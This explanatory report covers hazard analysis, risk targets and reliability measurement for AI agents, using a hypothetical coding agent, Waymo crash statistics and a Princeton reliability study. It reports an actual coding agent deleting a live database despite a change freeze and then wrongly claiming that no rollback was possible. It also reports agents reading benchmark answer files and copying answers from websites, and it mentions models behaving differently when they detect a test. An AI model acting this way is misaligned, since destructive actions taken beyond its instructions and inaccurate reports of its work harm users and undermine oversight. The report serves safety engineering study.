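| Agent | Website code, test copy, live database | Reads, writes, deletes | Results and error messages |
| Backup program | Backups | Makes a nightly copy | A log that nobody reads |

Even before listing any unsafe commands, the analyst can see that the engineer learns about the database only through the agent, and so has no way to tell if the agent's report is wrong.

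In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers how it could create a hazard under four headings. Someone may fail to give the command, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. At this stage, Mylius explains, the analyst does not consider why the action might happen or whether a safeguard already exists. Each unsafe control action then yields a requirement. Some of the results for the furniture company are:

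| Heading | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | 1. The engineer does not stop the agent after it starts deleting live records | H1 | The database alerts the engineer directly when a command deletes more than 100 records |
| Not given | 2. The agent does not order a backup before changing the layout of a live table | H1 | The database refuses layout changes unless a backup less than an hour old exists |
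| Given | 3. The agent deletes live records during a task that concerns the test copy | H1 | The agent's normal login works only on the test copy; live work needs a separate, temporary login |
| Given | 4. The engineer approves a command without knowing what it will change | H1, H3 | The approval screen shows the command and the database's own count of the live records it affects |
| Given | 5. The agent copies real customer records into code that the company publishes | H2 | The test copy contains only invented customers, and the agent cannot publish code after reading live records |
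| Wrong time or order | 6. The agent changes live data during a freeze | H1, H3 | During a freeze, the database rejects every change from the agent |
| Wrong time or order | 7. The agent removes an old field before the website has stopped using it | H3 | The database refuses to remove a field that the website has used in the past day |
| Wrong duration | 8. The agent stops partway through moving records to a new table | H1 | The database either completes a move in full or undoes all of it |
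| Wrong duration | 9. The agent keeps a table locked while it works on something else | H3 | The database releases any lock after 30 seconds |

The fourth step is to find the *causal scenarios*, the ways each unsafe action could come about. For example, the sixth entry, a change during a freeze, has several possible causes. The engineer may have announced the freeze only in the chat, where it is one instruction among many. The agent may have mistaken the live database for the test copy because their names are similar. Or it may have got an empty answer to a query, assumed the data was damaged and tried to repair it. A rule in the database prevents the change in all three cases, whatever the agent concludes. But the owner may also have lifted the freeze to release a feature before the spring sale, and preventing that requires a rule about who may lift a freeze and when.

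Most of the requirements in the table name the database as the enforcer because an agent may not follow a written instruction. Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar agent. Its user books a medical appointment, the agent moves a meeting to make room, and its email to the user's coworkers reveals the reason. A model told to leave private details out of emails will do so only most of the time. The enforceable version of this requirement labels each piece of data as private or public and has a separate program block private data from reaching the email tool. The researchers tested these rules in a formal model of the agent, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software found leaks without the rules and none with them. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

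### The Replit deletion

A real case closely resembles the furniture company's. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). He had also told it to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). The agent then said that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version, but Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". The AI-generated text of the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless describes the data loss as permanent.

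Three entries in the furniture company's table would probably have prevented the deletion. The third would have stopped the agent from reaching live data with its normal login. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced much the same fix, which automatically separates the development database from the live one. The fourth would have shown Lemkin the command before it ran, and the sixth would have enforced the freeze in the database instead of relying on the agent to follow it. The alert in the first entry would have come too late to save the records, but Lemkin would have received it directly from the database.

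The case also exposes a gap in the table, which has no entry for an engineer who fails to restore a good backup. Lemkin could have lost the data for good this way if he had believed the agent and not tried the rollback. The entry is missing because the control diagram leaves out the restore command. Adding that command produces a tenth entry and a requirement that the backup program report directly to the engineer which copies it can restore.

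This comparison is easier than real hazard analysis, since anyone who knows about the Replit case will think of freezes, but it does show that identifying a hazard is not enough. Lemkin had seen the danger and given the right instructions, but nothing outside the agent enforced them. It is less certain why the agent ignored them. The agent said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and the press repeated this widely. However, a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its own behaviour, so an investigator would want to check the logs.

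### What trials on AI have found

Much of the evidence on using these methods for AI comes from Shalaleh Rismani, an engineering researcher at McGill University, and several groups of colleagues. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. None had a background in safety engineering, and the interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it. Most participants liked having a structure to follow. They noticed that FMEA gave no systematic way to think about the people using a system, while STPA began with those people and what they valued. Several doubted that their employers would make time for either method. These were first impressions, so the interviews are better evidence about the obstacles to adopting the methods than about how well the methods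 work.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) compared FMEA and STPA directly by applying both to a tool that generates images from text. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such tools. The lead author ran both methods on three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and using the product to plan a film. Each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours. FMEA yielded 22, 14 and 11 failure modes in the three stages, and STPA yielded 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each.

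The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better, because one person wrote both sets of lists and did not try to make them complete. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed failures between teams, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. A company with a few days available might therefore give FMEA to the people who run a single process and STPA to someone who can see across teams. Rismani and colleagues advise starting STPA first, because interactions between parts are often harder to change than the parts themselves.

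*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems: a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards. It includes nine control diagrams, three for each system. A doctor who trusts the infection warning system too much may misdiagnose a baby, even if the system passes an accuracy test. The warning system's diagram also depends on hospital policy. The warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program is in effect controlling them.

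Mylius applied STPA to a more advanced system, an agent doing research inside an AI company, where the feared loss was the theft of secret code. Mylius started with six losses and 18 hazards, focused on one of each, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. Comparing the results with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario showed what STPA added. Many of the additions concerned people and management. For example, staff might detect a theft but delay the shutdown because they wanted to finish urgent research and the security team lacked the authority to overrule them. On the technical side, a command to wipe the agent's memory might fail without anyone noticing, because nothing confirmed that it had worked.

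Mylius acknowledges that the earlier sketch did not aim to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The exercise also did not examine a working system with its developers' help. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for causes of service failures. They found defects whose repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for the effort, though "likely" is a judgement made after the event, and the pilot concerned the reliability of ordinary software.

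Language models now do some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that creates an empty slot for every command under each of the four headings. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The quality of the analysis still depends heavily on the model used. When the tool analysed its own design, one pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 principles written to guide its analyses, and a weaker pair recovered 12.

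### How the work goes wrong

An analyst can make a mistake before listing any hazards by drawing the system's boundary around the model alone. At the furniture company, such an analysis would cover faulty code and bad commands but leave out the shared login, the backups and the freeze. One sign of this mistake is that every requirement is an instruction to the model or a change to its training. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they had little insight into what a model had learned and little control over it, so a boundary drawn there contains few things that anyone can change. Dobbe recommends extending the boundary to include the conditions that designers have some control over. A boundary can also be too wide. For the image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so Rismani and colleagues narrowed it to making and publishing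 one storyboard, where an artist chooses the prompts and decides what to release.

General-purpose systems are harder to analyse because they have no fixed list of hazards. Experience from aviation helps less here, since the designers of an airliner know what it is for and everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. Doshi and colleagues conclude that engineers should concentrate on agents built for one task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. This is sound advice for a company that can follow it, but many customers buy an agent because it can do many things. A workable division is for the developer to analyse what it controls, such as updates and access, and for each customer to analyse its own use. The analysis has failed if it lists hazards so general, such as "harmful output", that nobody can name a command that would produce them.

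Even a good analysis goes out of date. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, an update or a wider range of uses can change a system faster than its safeguards are updated, a cause of hazards that conventional STPA does not usually consider. The furniture company should repeat its analysis if the vendor replaces the agent's model or the engineer lets the agent issue refunds.

Some analysts list only the failures they have already heard of. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models, surveyed 86 more and compared their concerns with 874 reported incidents. The developers were generally aware of possible failures, but their efforts to deal with them were unsystematic and often inadequate early on, when they were choosing a model. If every item on a company's list resembles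 a published incident, and none involves the company's own deadlines, logins or handovers between teams, the analysts probably worked from memory. The example of the image filter that removed new English words came instead from following the method's steps.

No test can show that a list of hazards is complete. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published research, but this can only confirm what others have already noticed. Tetteh and colleagues use slots that guarantee an entry for every command in the control diagram, but not for commands the diagram leaves out, such as the furniture company's missing restore command.

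Two analysts who look for hazards separately can estimate how many they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first analyst finds 20 hazards, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards. If the second analyst also found half of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total. Together the two have found 25, so they have missed about five.

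The estimate is too low if both analysts have the same training and overlook the same hazards. It is too high if they describe one hazard in different words and nobody notices the match. This second error can be large. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists by shared words instead of by meaning, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower. After release, a company can also check its list by counting the recorded incidents that were not on it. If three of the first five are missing, the engineers should redraw the control diagram before adding more entries.

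## Setting a risk target and working out what would prove it

Once a company has listed a system's hazards, it needs a *risk target* and evidence that the system meets it to judge how much work on them is enough. A risk target is a limit on how often the company will accept a loss of a given severity. Other industries have used such targets for decades. Setting a target is fairly quick, but proving that a system meets it can take more testing than anyone could carry out.

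### How other industries decide what is safe enough

Aviation authorities in Europe and the US classify failures of an airliner's systems by their worst likely effect and set a maximum average frequency for each class.

| Class | Worst likely effect | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
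| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The authorities derived the last figure from the accident rate at the time. Airliners had a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. New aircraft were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. The authorities then guessed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance, or one in a billion hours. They also forbid any single failure, however unlikely, from causing a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues found this mixture of probability limits and absolute rules in all five fields they compared, which included nuclear power, finance and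 submarines.

Makers of industrial control equipment set a target for each protective function. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would become dangerous once in 10 years, and the company will accept an explosion once in 20,000 years. The automatic relief system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. This puts it at the third of four *safety integrity levels* in the international standard IEC 61508. That level covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the standard's approach as new in its day. Engineers had previously attempted the endless task of finding and fixing everything that could go dangerously wrong.

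British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. They can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose a £60,000 guard would remove a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of a death at a machine for 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.02 deaths, which is worth £40,000 if preventing one death is worth £2 million. The guard costs more than this, but not grossly more, so the employer would probably have to fit it. The safety regulator also regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost all cases.

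When a machine takes over a job from people, their safety record can serve as the target. For self-driving cars, the choice of people matters because the average driver's record includes crashes by drunk, tired and speeding drivers. A car could beat that record and still drive worse than a sober adult who is paying attention.

### What AI developers and regulators have adopted

Self-driving cars come closest to having a traditional risk target. The EU's 2022 rules for approving them suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 directs ministers to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than matching the average driver. In the US, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk" and checks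 each new version of its software against its own criteria before release.

For general-purpose models, developers and regulators have mostly adopted thresholds based on what a model can do. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to define such levels in advance and to model how serious harm could occur. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its severity, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, but lets developers choose the thresholds at which they act. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable. None of these rules sets a maximum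 probability of harm.

Touzet and colleagues propose one way to add it. Developers would model the routes from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely each is, and independent experts would audit the work. A regulator would compare the results with limits set beforehand and certify the model only if it met them. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers. Applying ALARP to the release of general-purpose models and giving their safeguards integrity levels are also still proposals.

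### How many trials a target requires

The most direct way to prove a failure rate is to run the system and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

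By this rule, 300 failure-free trials support a failure rate below 1%. Aviation's target of one failure per billion hours would require 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine 342,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

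The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that somebody notices every failure and that the system stays the same throughout. Every update changes an AI system, which breaks the last assumption. Trials may not resemble real use if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently.

The furniture company from the previous section can use the rule to work out what it would have to prove. In its fault tree, the coding agent has a 2% chance per year of destroying the live data. If the agent does 5,000 tasks a year, that is one destructive task in 250,000. Showing a rate that low by testing would take 750,000 clean tasks, or 150 years of the agent's normal work. The company also assumed in the tree that one backup in 20 is unusable. Sixty successful test restores in a row would support that figure, and a test every night would produce them in two months. The company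 could reduce the testing the agent needs by giving it a separate login for live data, which it needs for only 50 tasks a year. If the login works as intended, a 2% chance per year means that one in 2,500 of those tasks is destructive, and 7,500 clean trials are enough.

A failure rate that one customer can accept may be far too high for the vendor. If the vendor's customers give the system a million tasks a day, the furniture company's rate of one in 250,000 would mean four wiped databases a day. Heavy use also produces evidence quickly. The customers would get through 750,000 tasks in 18 hours, whereas an aircraft maker waits decades for comparable numbers. But the vendor can use this evidence only if someone detects the failures, and it arrives after release, when the failures are already harming customers.

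### Whether other evidence can replace the missing trials

Engineers have looked for ways around this arithmetic since they first let computers fly aircraft. At NASA, Butler and Finelli examined the main candidates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was the *reliability growth model*, which predicts a program's future failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix its faults. They found that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing.

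Another candidate was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and compare their outputs. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 30,000. If they fail independently, both fail on the same input about once in a billion, and testers would need only 90,000 failure-free trials of each version. But the failures may not be independent, and to confirm that the versions hardly ever fail together, testers would have to run the pair billions of times, which is the test they were hoping to avoid. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run a million tests on 27 versions of a program, written separately from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same doubt arises when a company uses one AI model to check another, especially if both were trained on similar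 data.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, concluded that a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again, if nothing was known about it beforehand. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives about an even chance of another thousand, but is little evidence that the system will last a million. To expect a million, an engineer must have had strong reasons to trust the system before the test began, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini judged that no available reasons were strong enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion. There are fewer such reasons to trust a large AI model than the software they had in mind, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour down as rules that an engineer could check.

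In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a developer can measure their rate far sooner. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before these cars went on sale.

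Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that anyone can claim only "relatively modest" levels of reliability on scientific grounds. Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to give up claims of extremely low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Aviation authorities approve flight software largely on evidence of how engineers developed and checked it. In other fields, designers can set a lower reliability target for the software. If a nuclear plant has a simple hard-wired shutdown system beside its computerised one, the computer may need to work only 999 times in 1,000, and about 3,000 realistic trials can show that. The arrangement helps only if the two systems do not share a cause of failure.

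### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo probably has the strongest large-scale safety record of any AI system. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

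Waymo takes its own crashes from its mandatory reports to the federal road safety regulator, and counts them no matter who was at fault or who was hurt. For human drivers, it divides the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then raises the human rate to account for the injury crashes that people do not report to the police, about 32% of the total. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

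The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reached a similar figure after analysing about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The second figure depends on judgement, because researchers had to read each report and decide whether a reasonable person would have called the police. It also varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage.

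Empty cars probably explain little of the difference. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%.

Other limits are harder to address. Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk ones, so the figures do not show whether the cars meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard. All the miles were driven on pre-mapped urban roads, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, and none of the cities gets much snow. The total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes. Waymo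 also combines results from every software version it has used. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT and thinks the software changes make firm conclusions difficult. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but wants cars that are "magnitudes safer" before the service expands.

### The freeway suspension

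On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

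It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May because of similar problems, and in June it told the federal regulator about more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the cars kept entering work zones.

The 82% figure could not have revealed this hazard, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. Even an average that included freeway crashes might have hidden it. If closed work zones made up one mile in 10,000, and a car were 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%. Aviation's method guards against this by setting a separate limit for each catastrophic failure, so good performance elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding one.

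Before the cars can return, California requires Waymo to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. If the state took "reliably" to mean entering fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any, most of which could be staged on a test track. The ban may reduce safety if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. But nobody can work out the size of that effect from Waymo's published comparison, because it covers only surface streets.

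### The dispute over numbers for catastrophes

Waymo can count crashes, but any probability for a rare, catastrophic AI outcome that has not happened has to come from a model or from expert judgement. Researchers disagree about whether such estimates help.

Touzet and colleagues argue for producing numerical estimates of risk, since tests of a model's capabilities do not show how much harm to expect. They want analysts to break each route to harm into steps, estimate each step with experts whose past forecasts have been checked, account for links between the steps and state the uncertainty. A company that releases a model without a numerical limit is still accepting some risk, but outsiders cannot see how much or object that it is too high.

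Critics of such estimates worry about false precision. If a route to harm has five steps and the estimated probability of each is three times too low, the combined estimate is 243 times too low. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A company under pressure to release a model could meet almost any limit by choosing favourable assumptions from such a range. An AI system that looks for ways around its controls also has no fixed failure rate to estimate.

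Nuclear power went through a similar dispute. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, calculated the probability of reactor accidents, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. A review committee found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident, so its list of what could go wrong proved more useful than its totals.

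The precedent is less encouraging for AI than it may look, because Rasmussen's team had complete drawings of the plants and records of how often pumps and valves failed. AI developers have no full blueprint of how a model works and little accident history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that such differences can themselves be informative. Here they suggest that AI risk models will be better at finding weak points than at producing a reliable estimate of total risk.

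A rough estimate can still be enough for some decisions. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a planned release somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in a million, even the most optimistic expert thinks the release exceeds it, and the developer should not go ahead. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the experts disagree about whether the release meets it, and quoting a midpoint would hide that disagreement. The developer then needs a safeguard that does not depend on the estimate. Touzet and colleagues want hard guarantees for the most severe risks but accept that today's opaque models make them difficult to obtain. For now, such guarantees are easier to get from ordinary software around the model. For example, the furniture company's database can reject every delete command from the agent's login, which works however often the agent sends one.

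## Measuring reliability and comparing it with aviation

A failure rate measures how often a system goes wrong, but not whether the same tasks fail each time, whether the system gives any warning, or how much damage a failure does. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry assess these questions separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts that approach to AI agents. The Princeton University group tested 15 language models released between March 2024 and May 2026 and found that accuracy had improved a lot over that time, but reliability only a little.

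The Princeton group uses "reliability" more broadly than engineers usually do. Engineers formally define reliability as a probability, but nobody can yet calculate it for an agent because there is no agreed meaning of failure, no fixed range of tasks and no stated set of conditions. For example, people would disagree about whether an agent had failed if it got the right result by an unsafe route. The group therefore measured several kinds of behaviour that matter in older industries, and presents the results as a first step towards the formal definition.

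### The four dimensions and how the group tested them

The group's twelve metrics fall under four dimensions. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether repeated attempts use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether those actions come in the same order |
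| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between attempts |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives a change in data formats or tool names |
| Robustness | Prompts | How much accuracy survives a rewording of the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time |
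| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How small the squared gap between confidence and result is, on average |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

An agent can have perfect calibration but no discrimination between good and bad results. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which results to check. "Safety" here means only that failures do limited damage, which is much narrower than freedom from unacceptable losses in the whole system.

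The tests used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. τ-bench ("tau-bench") simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated passenger, follows the airline's policies and changes bookings in a database. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

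Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also used an older model, GPT-4o, to reword each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. In other runs, the group made tools fail or changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, so the safety results include any mistakes it made as a judge.

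### Two of the formulas

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose the furniture company is choosing between two coding agents that each complete 90% of their tasks. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. The second always succeeds on nine out of ten kinds of task and always fails on the tenth, so it scores 1. At 5,000 tasks a year, either agent would fail about 500 times. The engineer can learn which tasks the second agent fails and do them by hand, but the first agent could fail on any task. Given the same task five times, the first agent would have only a 59% chance of succeeding every time.

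Five attempts are rather few for this formula. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but five attempts can never split evenly, and it would average 0.2. An earlier version of the formula was worse. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online record of its results, that version scored any task 0 if its attempts did not all end the same way. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times, whereas the corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

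The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of the violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96.

Rare disasters hardly affect this score. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a reason to stop, whatever the other scores are.

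Even on its own, the safety score could mislead the furniture company. An agent that wiped the live database once in 500 tasks would do it ten times a year, yet its score of 0.998 would round to 1.00. The test would probably miss the problem anyway, because it has only 130 trials (five attempts at each of 26 tasks). If none of them had a violation, that would at best be evidence that the violation rate is below 2.3%.

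### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The next table compares older and newer models from the same company. Its figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page on Google, the GPT-5.5 results above and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last two columns show how much of the older model's gap to a perfect score the newer model closed.

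| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Accuracy gap closed | Reliability gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 50% | About 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 37% | About 25% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 48% | About 40% |

Reliability lagged in all three comparisons, but by much less on τ-bench than on GAIA. Comparing the raw gains exaggerates the lag, because the reliability scores started closer to their maximum and had less room to rise. This explains less of the lag on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's more open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail.

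Consistency improved little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of questions correctly but scored only 0.61 for consistency, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Agents generally chose the same kinds of action on each attempt but took them in a different order, which makes their work harder to review or undo. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The group attributes this to large models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their attempts vary more.

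Calibration, one aspect of predictability, was better in newer models, especially Anthropic's, although most were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Results for discrimination were mixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy of the 15 models, but its discrimination scores were 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, both close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. A company that used this model's stated confidence to decide which results to check would do little better than choosing them at random.

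Most agents handled tool failures almost perfectly, though the test was fairly mild. The test program introduced faults into only one call in five and allowed up to three retries, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so about one call in 50 failed permanently. Rewording the task reduced performance more. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 31% fewer correct answers on GAIA, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 12% fewer.

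Reliability scores are useful only alongside accuracy, because an agent can score high on reliability while answering most questions wrong. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that answered 25.7% of questions correctly has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 76.2% correctly. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, matches Gemini 3.5 Flash on outcome consistency because it failed most questions on every attempt.

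One objection to measuring reliability, that it will improve on its own as models become more capable, is partly right. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and under the formula, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.96 at 99% accuracy. But at 80% the minimum is only 0.36, so two equally accurate agents can still behave very differently. None of the 15 models averaged more than 80%, though the newest dates from May 2026, and later models may be accurate enough that their consistency can vary less.

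The results also depend on how the group ran the tests. It tried only one *scaffold* (the program that connects a model to its tools) on each benchmark. While checking the GAIA scaffold, it found that agents could read the correct answers in a file, and that many had gone straight to websites with copies of the answers. An agent that looked up every answer would seem accurate and consistent even if it couldn't do the tasks. The group blocked these routes before publishing its final results.

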